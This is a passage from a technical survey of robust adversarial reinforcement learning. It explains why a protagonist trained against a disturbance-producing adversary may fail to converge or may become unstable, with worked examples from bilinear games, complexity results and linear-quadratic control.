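An exact result of this kind exists for a different adversary. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) prove that CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors that fit a given budget. In the example of the ten simulators, an adversary that can multiply each simulator's probability by at most 1/α, which is 5, raises the two worst from 0.1 to 0.5 each and gives the others zero. The average return is then 2, the same as the CVaR.

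The CVaR adversary can only make possible outcomes more likely, and its budget is a ratio of probabilities. RARL's budget is a force, and its adversary can cause episodes that have zero probability under any distribution of masses and frictions. RARL also has no distribution over simulators, so it has no percentiles and no formula for converting a cap of 10 N into a value of α. Its adversary looks for the lowest return it can cause, not the average return over the worst share of episodes. The link to CVaR is therefore an analogy and doesn't help choose the cap.

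### Learned against random disturbances

If an adversary helps because it finds hard cases, training against it should make a policy more robust than training with random disturbances of the same size. Random disturbances rarely form a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot can be pushed from four sides and falls only if ten pushes in a row come from the left. Ten random pushes would all come from the left about once in a million attempts, while an adversary can learn to push from the left every time.

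The results for the four-legged robot were similar. Shi and colleagues' random pushes never knocked it over in 1,000 trials, though their learned adversary could always topple it when it ran the same policy. The comparison is not quite equal, because the random pushes changed direction no more than about once every two seconds, while the adversary could change its push at every control step. Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the robot by joystick for five minutes each, and three succeeded.

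A policy trained with random forces of up to 100 N withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but it still failed against an adversary limited to the same maximum force. Further training against the adversary made the policy even more robust, although some of that gain may have come from training longer rather than from the adversary.

Shi and colleagues then tested a controller built for rough underground terrain. The robot fell when an adversary could alter its commands and distort its estimate of its tilt by up to 3°. They trained the controller further in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. After that, newly trained adversaries could not make the robot fall even with tilt errors of up to 5°, and it followed its commands almost as accurately as before.

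The humanoid experiments give the most direct comparison of random and adversarial training on a real robot. Zhang, Cao and colleagues used the same kinds of disturbance and the same limits for both, then walked the robot over each terrain 20 times.

| Terrain | Successes after random disturbances | Successes after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
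| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all terrains, the totals are 64 successes in 100 and 90 in 100. The difference is large, but the walks don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The adversary also chose when to act, so the benefit may depend on the timing as much as on learning which disturbance to apply.

Lee and Lee's results are less favourable to plain RARL. They also trained policies with a random sideways force at every step, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. On a cart with two linked poles, where the adversary's limit was 5, training with random forces beat RARL under constant test forces of up to 2 and for most changes of mass. RARL did better at forces of 4 and 6. With a single pole, RARL did better in all the main tests. Under the largest force, its cost was 28.48, compared with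 41.01 for random forces. However, the adversary's limit in the single-pole task was 2.5, and the random force exceeded that about 40% of the time, so it may have been too strong.

Lee and Lee's own method restrains the adversary, and on the double pole it beat random forces at every force tested. Its average advantage across the changes of mass was too small to distinguish from chance. In the aircraft experiments by Marquis and colleagues, the adversary needed 500 rounds to overtake random errors. A learned adversary seems to help most when failures require a particular sequence of disturbances and the protagonist has enough training to learn from them. On simple tasks, random forces can provide much of the same benefit.

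### Robustness from entropy alone

Policies trained by maximum-entropy methods such as SAC, which add a bonus for random actions, gain some robustness without any adversary. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. With standard training, the robot learned one route and almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers later placed on that route. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and some still worked.

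The simplest part of their theory concerns changes to the reward. Let an adversary choose the reward function from a set of functions close to the original r. Against a policy π, its worst choice is r − log π(a|s), which takes most from the actions that the policy favours. Averaged over the policy's own actions, this becomes

```
E[r − log π(a|s)] = E[r] + entropy of π
```

which is the maximum-entropy objective with a temperature of 1. The entropy bonus therefore has the same effect as an opponent that punishes predictable actions. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already shown an equivalence with robustness to reward changes.

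For changes in the physics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound instead of an equality. The agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it is meant to earn:

```
pessimistic reward = (1/T)·log r + entropy of the next state
```

where T is the number of steps in an episode and r must be positive. The logarithm makes a fall in reward from 2 to 1 count as much as a fall from 100 to 50. The entropy term favours states whose outcomes are already unpredictable, and calculating it generally requires a model of the environment. It can be dropped if the environment is equally random everywhere. Maximising the entropy objective on this reward then raises a floor under the worst case over a set of altered environments. The set grows with the policy's entropy, so a small temperature gives little protection. It also differs from the sets used in H-infinity control, and Eysenbach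 and Levine don't know whether the result extends to those.

In one experiment, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst shift in the hole's position. Both standard and maximum-entropy policies succeeded with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 or 2 cm, and both failed at larger shifts. They also repeated Tessler and colleagues' tests with changed masses, using five seeds. With a high temperature, maximum-entropy training did at least as well as training against the takeover and mixture adversaries, without needing a second player.

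When an experiment adds an adversary to SAC, part of the robustness may come from SAC's entropy bonus. A fair baseline is therefore SAC without an adversary, tried at several temperatures.

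## Why can two competing learners fail to converge?

The equilibrium guarantee is useful only if training reaches an equilibrium or comes close to one. Most adversarial training uses gradient descent-ascent, in which the protagonist changes its parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest, and the adversary changes its own in the direction that lowers it fastest. This method can fail to reach the equilibrium even when each player has a single parameter and the gradients are exact.

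### Circling the equilibrium

Let the protagonist pick a number x to raise f(x, y) = xy, while the adversary picks a number y to lower it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players update at the same moment with step size η, the rule is

```
x_new = x + η·y
y_new = y − η·x
```

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

```
x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)·(x² + y²)
```

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to their current position, so it follows the tangent of a circle centred on the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance itself grows to about 1.64 times its original value in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this down (1,000 steps of 0.01 increase the distance by only 5%), but no step size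 makes the distance shrink.

In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) analysed this game because similar oscillations appear when an image generator trains against a network that tries to spot its fakes. They compared simultaneous updates with alternating ones, in which the adversary responds to the new x instead of the old one. Under alternating updates, x² + η·xy + y² stays constant, so the players follow an ellipse. With η = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium varies by about 5% and never settles. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends this to games of the same form with many parameters. The players stay within bounds as long as the step size is below a limit, which is 2 for xy.

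The RARL loop also alternates, but it can give each player several updates per turn. In the xy game, the gradient for x doesn't change while y is frozen, so ten updates of size 0.1 amount to one update of size 1. With ten updates per turn, the players return exactly to their starting point every six rounds. With more than 20, the combined step exceeds 2 and the players move further and further from the equilibrium. Freezing the opponent for longer does not make the players converge here, because each player overshoots more in its turn.

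The game of strides and pushes has the same structure. If the protagonist takes the long stride with probability p and the adversary pushes from behind with probability q, the expected payoff works out as

```
J = 1.5 + 4·(p − 1/4)·(q − 1/2)
```

which is the xy game with its centre moved to the equilibrium. Allowing both players to randomise creates an equilibrium, but gradient learners then circle around it until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

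Gidel and colleagues prove that under alternating updates of xy the average of the positions approaches the equilibrium, although the positions themselves do not. Under simultaneous updates even the average diverges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves a similar result for zero-sum games with constraints, such as probabilities that must stay between 0 and 1. If the equilibrium lies away from the limits, the error of the average after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T. Averaging is less helpful for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't average their behaviour. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that in practice people almost always keep the final networks.

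### Stopping in the wrong place

Two learners can also settle on something that isn't an equilibrium. Kamalaruban and colleagues give an example in which the protagonist picks θ to raise, and the adversary picks ω to lower, the payoff

```
f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω        with θ and ω between −2 and 2
```

The equilibrium is (0, 0), where the payoff is 0. The gradient with respect to θ is ω(2θω − 1), and with respect to ω it is θ(2θω − 1). Both are zero at the equilibrium, but also at every point on the curve θω = 1/2, where the payoff is −1/4.

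On that curve the protagonist's payoff is as low as it can be. If the adversary stays at ω = 1/2, for instance, the payoff is θ²/4 − θ/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Moving to θ = 0 or θ = 2 would raise the payoff to 0. But the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a learner that follows only the gradient gets no signal to move.

The limit of very small steps shows where training ends up:

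```
dθ/dt =  ω(2θω − 1)
dω/dt = −θ(2θω − 1)

d(θ² + ω²)/dt = 2θω(2θω − 1) − 2θω(2θω − 1) = 0
```

The players thus stay at a constant distance r from the equilibrium, moving only around a circle, and can't reach the equilibrium unless they start there. On that circle θω is never more than r²/2, so the circle meets the curve θω = 1/2 only if r is at least 1. Players that start closer than 1 go round for ever, while those that start further away stop where their circle meets the curve. From (1.5, 0), for example, they move to about (1.46, 0.34), and the payoff drops from 0 to −1/4.

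Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that training ends on the curve when θω starts above 1/2. Their summary of the theorem adds that other starts may converge to the equilibrium. That can't be right for the small-step dynamics, because their proof shows that θ² + ω², the squared distance from the equilibrium, stays constant. The proof also covers starts that the theorem leaves out, such as (1.5, 0), where θω = 0 but training still ends on the curve. With simultaneous steps of finite size, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 + η²(2θω − 1)² at each step, so even players that start near the equilibrium drift outwards until they can reach the curve.

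The protagonist can't climb out of its valley, even though any small movement would raise its payoff. The players come to rest on the part of the curve where θ is larger in magnitude than ω. The payoff there curves more steeply in the adversary's direction, so when the protagonist climbs a little, the adversary's correction more than cancels the gain. Better information about curvature does not help. Kamalaruban and colleagues show that if both players use Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature, the product θω never changes, so a pair that starts with a non-zero product can never reach (0, 0). They propose adding random noise to the updates, and they argue that the trap becomes more likely as more directions behave this way.

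Training can also stall because the adversary is too strong. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving task in which the adversary picks the weather and the starting speed. If the adversary can pick a snowstorm and a speed at which every driver would crash, all policies have the same worst case. The max-min objective then ranks a careful driver no higher than one that does nothing, and the protagonist never practises in weather it could handle. An exact solver would face the same tie, so gradient descent-ascent is not at fault.

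### The order of play

Von Neumann's proof that max-min equals min-max works because the payoff is linear in each player's mixing probabilities, but the payoff isn't linear in a neural network's parameters. If one network walks with long strides and another with short ones, averaging their parameters doesn't produce a network that picks between the two at random, and the result may not be able to walk at all. As a function of the parameters, the return has hills and valleys for both players, so it matters who commits first.

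Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, illustrate this failure to converge with the payoff sin(x + y), which the protagonist tries to maximise by choosing x and the adversary tries to minimise by choosing y. Whichever player chooses second can get its best payoff, which is 1 for the protagonist and −1 for the adversary. The game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, not even a local one, because the adversary gains by leaving any peak and the protagonist gains by leaving any trough. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent adds η·cos(x + y) to x and subtracts the same amount from y, so the sum and the payoff stay constant while the two parameters drift in opposite directions for ever. Someone watching only the return might mistake the flat line for convergence.

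Jin and colleagues argue that robust training is a game in which one player commits and the other replies, so a local solution should reflect that order. They call their version a local minimax point. In their paper the player who minimises goes first. With the signs reversed so that the protagonist goes first, (θ\*, ω\*) is such a point if

```
f(θ*, ω*) ≤ f(θ*, ω)                            for every ω close to ω*
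f(θ*, ω*) ≥ min over ω′ near ω* of f(θ, ω′)     for every θ close to θ*
```

At a local minimax point, the adversary can't lower the return with a small change, and the protagonist can't raise it with a small change once the adversary has made a small reply. The reply may be larger than the protagonist's change, but it must shrink to zero as that change does. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes this as robust optimisation on an infinitesimal scale. Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, but the converse is false.

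The payoff θ² − 5θω + ω², adapted from one of their examples, shows the difference. At (0, 0), the protagonist would gain θ² by moving to a nonzero θ if the adversary stayed at zero, so (0, 0) is not an equilibrium. But the adversary's best reply to θ is ω = 2.5θ, which changes the payoff to −5.25θ², so a protagonist that expects this reply does better to stay at zero.

Whether gradient descent-ascent also stays there depends on how fast each player learns. With very small steps and equal speeds, the players circle (0, 0). They spiral in if the adversary learns faster and spiral out if it learns more slowly. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the adversary's speed relative to the protagonist's grows without limit, the points where training can stably settle become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. At any fixed ratio of speeds, training may settle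 at other points or fail to settle at a local minimax point.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, whose best results with the takeover adversary came when the protagonist was updated ten times for each adversary update. The theorem describes which points training can converge to when gradients are exact. It doesn't cover how good the resulting policy is, or how to divide a limited number of noisy updates between the players.

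A local minimax point can also be a poor solution. In the earlier example, every point on the curve θω = 1/2 is a local minimax point unless it is at the edge of the permitted range. If the protagonist changes θ slightly, the adversary can adjust ω to restore the product to 1/2, and the payoff is −1/4 again. The protagonist can guarantee a payoff of 0 only by making a large move, to θ = 0.

In some games no local minimax point exists, and the gradient may not be zero at the protagonist's best choice. Suppose the protagonist chooses θ to maximize the payoff cos ω − 0.2θω, and the adversary chooses ω between −2π and 2π to minimize it. The protagonist's worst-case payoff is highest at θ = 0, where ω = π and ω = −π are equally damaging. However, lowering θ would raise the payoff against ω = π, and raising θ would raise it against ω = −π. A robust policy is often balanced between two attacks in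 this way, so an adversary that uses only one attack at a time keeps pushing the protagonist away from it.

### How hard is the problem in general?

Better algorithms avoid some of these failures, and complexity theory partly answers whether any algorithm could avoid them all. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) consider smooth payoffs that may have hills and valleys for both players. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has even an approximate equilibrium in fixed choices. They then consider a weaker condition, an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Such a point always exists if δ is small enough compared with ε.

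Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the solution may be at the end of an exponentially long path. Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of these problems, though nobody has proved that there is none.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on this open question. It concerns the number of queries two competing learners need, where each query gives the payoff and its gradient at one point. In the worst case, this number is exponential in at least one of four quantities: the number of parameters, the accuracy 1/ε, how sharply the payoff can change, and how sharply its gradient can change. The number of queries a single learner needs to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

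Each gradient step by a single learner lowers the quantity it is minimising, so the learner can't return to an earlier point. If that quantity has a lower bound, only a limited number of steps can lower it by a meaningful amount. With two learners, a step by one can raise the quantity the other is minimising, so the pair can return to where they started. The xy game is a simple case, because the learners move in circles and no quantity can keep decreasing around a circle.

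For several years it was unclear whether the 2020 result applied to games like RARL's. Its proof relies on coupled constraints, in which one player's position restricts where the other may go, but in RARL the cap on the adversary's force is the same whatever the protagonist does. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that even a many-parameter version of xy can be PPAD-hard under coupled constraints.

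Three papers from 2026 remove the need for such ties. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each parameter has its own fixed range. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed can be exponential in the number of parameters, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries.

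Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) study the case where each player has only one parameter in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They show that no algorithm can find a solution in time proportional to a power of the number of digits of accuracy required, unless a class of problems that most researchers think is hard is easy. Any deterministic algorithm also needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, so making the error ε a hundred times smaller requires at least ten times as many queries. This growth is far slower than the exponential growth with many parameters.

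Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that this hardness is a more fundamental reason why adversarial systems are difficult to train, but their theorem doesn't establish that. It proves that there are payoffs on which every fast algorithm fails, and the proof builds those payoffs by encoding logical circuits in them. Nobody has shown that the return of a walking robot has anything like this structure. Finding the best parameters for a single network is also intractable in the worst case, yet single-agent reinforcement learning often works.

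Some kinds of structure make the problem much easier. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues note that if the constraints are separate and the adversary's side of the problem is a simple bowl whatever the protagonist chooses, a suitable local solution can be found with only a polynomial number of queries. The xy game is easier still, yet gradient descent-ascent fails on it. So a training run that cycles is not evidence that its task is hard in the sense of these theorems, because a different update rule might solve it quickly.

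The theorems are also about finding stationary points, which are not necessarily robust policies. For example, the curve θω = 1/2 consists of stationary points with a bad payoff. A protagonist could also become much more robust in a training run that never converges.

### Old data and moving targets

The examples so far give each player the exact gradient of the current game. In deep reinforcement learning, the players estimate the gradient from data that may come from an earlier version of the game. The protagonist's effective environment includes the adversary, so whenever the adversary learns, the same action in the same state leads to different rewards and next states than before, which is called non-stationarity. In *UACER*, a paper on training with several critics, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame non-stationarity for unstable updates and slow or failed convergence, especially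 in complex high-dimensional tasks.

In the xy game, simultaneous updates differ from alternating ones only in that the adversary responds to an x that is one step old, but this turns a closed orbit into an outward spiral. Longer delays make the spiral grow faster. If η is 0.01 and both players respond to where the opponent was ten steps ago, the distance from equilibrium grows to about 2.8 times its initial value in 1,000 steps, compared with 5% growth when both respond to the current position.

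Algorithms such as SAC and DDPG introduce this kind of delay because they learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In the game of strides and pushes, suppose the buffer holds 1,000 plays, all against a push from the front, and the adversary then switches to pushing from behind. A critic whose only input is the stride estimates each stride's value by averaging over the stored plays. Even if the protagonist tries both strides equally often, the long stride's estimate becomes the higher one only once new plays fill more than half of the buffer. For about 500 plays, the critic therefore rates the short stride, which now earns 1, above the long stride, which earns 3. By then the adversary may have switched again.

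A critic that takes both players' actions as input avoids part of this problem. A long stride against a push from behind has the same result whenever it happened, so old records remain accurate. They may still be unhelpful if they contain few examples of what the adversary does now. RARL avoids this shortage by using fresh batches. However, old data may keep the protagonist from forgetting attacks that the adversary has stopped using.

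The critic has a further source of delay because its training targets include its own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose the protagonist earns 1 per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If the adversary then finds an attack that cuts the reward to 0.8, the correct value falls to 80, but the critic's next target is 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. Each time the critic fits its target and the target is recalculated, the error shrinks by only 1%, so halving it takes 69 rounds.

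Single-agent methods also have moving targets, because the agent's own policy changes. Slowly updated copies of the critics steady these targets, but they also delay the targets' response to a new attack. In the training loop that Wu and colleagues describe, the copies change only at the start of each round, before the adversary and then the protagonist learn. The protagonist's critics therefore train on targets from copies that predate the adversary's latest changes.

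It is hard to say how much of the trouble in real training runs comes from these delays. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues give non-stationarity as the reason for their method and argue for it from how the training loop works. Adversarial training also started slowly in the aircraft experiments by Marquis and colleagues, which fits the idea, but stale records can't explain the slow start because those experiments used PPO, which has no replay buffer.

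## What goes wrong even in a linear system with exact gradients?

Adversarial training can fail without any of the causes described so far, such as circling, bad stationary points or old data. Zhang, Hu and Başar applied the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues to a game in which every stationary point is an equilibrium, and gave both players exact gradients. Training still made the system unstable. Control theorists had known the solution of this game for decades, so the learners' errors are easy to identify.

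### The linear-quadratic game

The state x is a vector, such as the position and speed of a cart. The protagonist chooses a control u and the adversary a disturbance w:

```
next state      = A·x + B·u + C·w
cost of a step  = xᵀQx + uᵀRᵘu − wᵀRʷw
```

A, B and C are fixed matrices that describe the machine, and Q, Rᵘ and Rʷ are positive definite weights. The objective adds up penalties for the state's distance from zero and for the protagonist's effort over an unlimited number of steps. The protagonist tries to minimise this total, and the adversary tries to maximise it. As in Morimoto and Doya's method, the adversary incurs a penalty for disturbance, here wᵀRʷw, instead of facing a cap.

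Under standard assumptions, both players can reach the equilibrium with linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Training then only has to find two matrices, K and L. The state evolves as

```
next state = (A − BK − CL)·x
```

When x is a single number, the factor in brackets is the loop gain. If it is 0.5, the state halves at every step. If its magnitude is 1 or more, the state does not shrink towards zero, and the total cost may be infinite or undefined.

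The total cost is nonconvex in K and nonconcave in L. Even so, *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) showed that its stationary points are equilibria. Each player's gradient is the product of two matrices, and one of them, Σ, measures how much the state varies in each direction. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible, so a gradient can be zero only when the other matrix is zero. Setting that matrix to zero for both players gives a pair of equations that combine into a generalised Riccati equation. Control theorists already used this equation to find the equilibrium, as Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*.

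### An example with one state

Zhang, Hu and Başar's main example has a single number as its state, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Rᵘ = 1 and Rʷ = 2.0736. Without control, the state grows 2.7 times larger at every step. Substituting the linear policies gives

```
loop gain       = 2.7 + 0.45·K + 0.15·L
cost of a step  = (1 + K² − 2.0736·L²)·x²
total cost      = (1 + K² − 2.0736·L²) / (1 − gain²)
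```

where the total is for a start at x = 1 and holds only if the gain is between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834, with a gain of 0.36 and a total cost of about 34. Near this point the cost curves upwards in K and downwards in L, so small steps bring both players closer, unlike in the xy game. The trouble starts further away.

Suppose training begins at K = −4.6 with no disturbance. The gain is 0.63, so the system is stable. The total cost is 36.7, not much higher than the 32.9 for K\* without an adversary, and an ordinary test would show no sign of a problem.

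When K is frozen and the adversary learns, raising L from 0 to 1 increases the total cost to 51, and raising it to 2 increases it to 103. The gain reaches 1 when L = 0.37/0.15, or about 2.47. Each step there still costs 9.5x², so the total grows without limit as L approaches this value. The adversary therefore has no best response to converge to, and following the gradient takes it into the unstable region. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still crossed the boundary.

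Training can also fail from a starting policy that, unlike K = −4.6, can withstand the adversary. At K = −6.6 the gain without an adversary is −0.27, so the control overshoots slightly and the state changes sign at each step. The adversary's best response, L = −2.5606, increases the overshoot. The gain becomes −0.65 and the total cost 54.1, but the system remains stable.

The adversary then keeps this L fixed while the protagonist learns. The cost of a step is now (K² − 12.6)x², and the gain is 2.316 + 0.45K.

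| K | Loop gain | Cost of a step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 31.0x² | 54.1 |
| −5.5 | −0.16 | 17.7x² | 18.1 |
| −4.0 | 0.52 | 3.4x² | 4.6 |
| −3.2 | 0.88 | −2.4x² | −10.1 |
| −3.0 | 0.97 | −3.6x² | −53.7 |

The protagonist starts in the right direction but passes the equilibrium at K ≈ −5.5 and continues. The frozen adversary applies a disturbance 2.56 times the state, whatever the effect, and incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step. The game is zero-sum, so this penalty lowers the protagonist's total cost by the same amount. Once K is above about −3.55, the penalty exceeds the protagonist's own costs, so the protagonist benefits from keeping the state large for as long as possible. Its total cost falls without bound as K approaches −2.92, where the gain reaches 1. Here too, Zhang, Hu and Başar found that a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ only delayed the instability.

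Alternating best responses can therefore destabilise a system that started out robust. Giving each player more updates per turn makes this more likely here, because the protagonist has more time to exploit a fixed opponent.

### Which starting policies are safe?

By increasing its effort, the adversary can drive the cost to infinity if it brings the gain to 1 or −1 while each step still has a positive cost. It can do this when the starting policy is K = −4.6, because the gain reaches 1 at L = 2.47 and the cost of a step stays positive until L = 3.27. It cannot when the starting policy is K = −6.6, because the penalty brings the cost of a step down to zero at L = −4.64, before the gain reaches −1 at L = −4.87.

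Zhang, Hu and Başar's robust stability condition extends this to matrices. K must stabilise the system when there is no disturbance, and the Riccati equation

```
P = Q + KᵀRᵘK + (A − BK)ᵀ·P̃·(A − BK)
P̃ = P + P·C·(Rʷ − CᵀPC)⁻¹·CᵀP
```

must have a smallest positive semidefinite solution P for which Rʷ − CᵀPC is positive definite. The number xᵀPx is then the worst total cost that the adversary can cause from the starting state x. If K meets the condition, the adversary has exactly one best response that keeps the system stable. The condition is also almost necessary for the adversary's problem to have a finite answer.

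An equivalent test comes from H-infinity control. Measure the disturbance with the weight Rʷ, measure the protagonist's costs with Q and Rᵘ, and require that the system amplify the disturbance by a factor below 1. In the example, this becomes

```
0.15·√(1 + K²)  /  (1.44·(1 − |2.7 + 0.45·K|))  <  1
```

The left side is 1.33 at K = −4.6, 0.95 at K = −6.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Without an adversary, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95, roughly two fifths of that range, are robustly stable.

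### A double loop that converges

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to let the adversary respond fully after every small change to the protagonist. They use natural gradients, which here means multiplying each gradient by the inverse of Σ.

```
start from a robustly stable K
repeat:
    reset L to 0
    improve L by natural gradient steps until it reaches the best response L(K)
    take one natural gradient step in K, with L(K) fixed
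```

Their theorem assumes that the Riccati equation for the equilibrium has a suitable solution and that the starting K is robustly stable. The step size for K must also be at most 1/(2‖Rᵘ + BᵀP̃B‖), with P̃ calculated at the starting K. Every later K is then robustly stable, and K converges to K\*. The guaranteed rate for the outer loop is O(1/N), where N is the number of steps in K. The inner loop converges faster, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

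In the example, the largest permitted step size at K = −6.6 is about 0.018. One step of that size moves K to −5.78 and lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0, close to the equilibrium value of 34. The protagonist follows the same gradient as in the failed run, but the adversary changes its policy before the protagonist can exploit it.

K may not stay robustly stable during training. In linear-quadratic control without an adversary, the cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so a method that keeps lowering the cost can't cross the boundary. In the game, this barrier can be missing. In the example, the worst-case cost is only about 48 at the edge of the robust range, near K = −4.95, and infinite just beyond it.

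When K is a matrix, a plain gradient step can lower the cost averaged over starting states and still take K out of the robust set. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why natural gradient steps of suitable size avoid this in a version of the game with finite episodes. Such a step never raises the worst-case cost from any starting state, which keeps K inside the set.

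The requirement for a robustly stable start is harder to meet. RARL begins with random networks, and in the example even K = 0, which applies no control, gives an amplification factor of 2.7. Zhang, Hu and Başar suggest first finding any K that stabilises the undisturbed system, then adjusting it until the amplification factor falls below 1. They did this starting from K = −4.6, and training then reached the equilibrium quickly, even with one update per player per turn. The adjustment requires measuring the amplification factor from a model or from data, and they left to later work a proof that it always succeeds.

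They also tried schemes that needed less computation than the double loop. From a robustly stable starting policy, training usually worked when the agent and adversary each made one update per turn. To their surprise, simultaneous updates with equal step sizes usually worked too. But some runs with several adversary updates per turn failed even from a robustly stable start, and they could not say exactly which starting policies these schemes need. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that alternating updates, several adversary updates per turn, and a higher learning rate for the adversary can each diverge in the finite-episode game, however small the steps.

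### Learning from samples

The 2020 theorem uses exact gradients, which normally require the matrices A, B and C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave the first guarantee for finding the equilibrium from a finite number of simulated episodes. Their method makes a small random change to a policy, runs an episode and records the cost. Averaging many such changes, each weighted by its cost, estimates the gradient. The learner needs only the costs and the states, not the matrices.

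The number of episodes needed to get within ε of the equilibrium under that guarantee grows roughly as ε⁻⁹, so ten times the accuracy takes a billion times as many. Wu, Barakat and colleagues reduced this to about ε⁻² in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2023), so the same gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Part of the saving comes from training one adversary per outer step and reusing it for every random change to K, whereas the earlier method trains a new adversary for each change. The comparison is not exact, because they measure ε by the final policy's cost and the earlier paper used the average size of the gradient.

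Wu, Barakat and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients, the gap between the latest policy's cost and the equilibrium value shrinks by a constant factor at each step (a linear rate). This is much faster than O(1/N), but the guarantee holds only for episodes of a fixed length. A state can't grow forever in a finite episode, although an adversary can still make the cost arbitrarily large if the protagonist leaves the robust set. The researchers leave the infinite-horizon game, where stability is a separate problem, to future work. Their method also needs a starting policy that can withstand the adversary.

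### What carries over to nonlinear control?

A reviewer of Zhang, Hu and Başar's paper pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and asked why anyone who knows the matrices would not use classical robust control. Classical control would usually be the better choice for a linear system with known matrices. The theory is more useful for diagnosing what can go wrong in RARL, and the conference's meta-reviewer likewise wrote that the linear results could inform solutions for nonlinear systems.

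The linear analysis partly extends to nonlinear systems. The equilibrium controller's cost bound also covers nonlinear disturbances, so Cw can represent the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear. This does not guarantee that neural networks will find a robust controller, and Zhang, Hu and Başar list nonlinear systems as future work.

Both failures in the example also depend on the penalty. RARL caps the adversary's force instead, and a capped force can't make a stable linear loop unstable. At K = −4.6, for example, a disturbance of at most 1 can keep the state at most about 0.41 (0.15/0.37) from zero in the long run. The protagonist has no reason to keep the state large, because it gets no reward from the adversary's effort.

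A cap on the adversary does not remove the danger. A walking robot has limited torque and can fall over, so even a capped push may put it in a state it can't recover from. Modelling errors are not always capped either. If the true value of A is above 3.07 instead of 2.7, the error grows with the state, and the controller K = −4.6 is unstable even without an adversary. The equilibrium controller stays stable for values of A up to about 3.47.

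*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies a linear system with both random noise and an adversary whose average power has a fixed limit. If the limit is zero, the problem is ordinary linear-quadratic control, and if there is no random noise, it is the H-infinity problem. The solution starts from a version that penalizes the adversary instead, so the fixed limit and the penalty are closely related.

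The imbalance between the players also appears in deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), Zhai, Luo and colleagues argue that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. An adversary that is too strong can destabilise the system and bias the data, which may make the final policy less robust. They therefore constrain the adversary so that the system stays stable during training.

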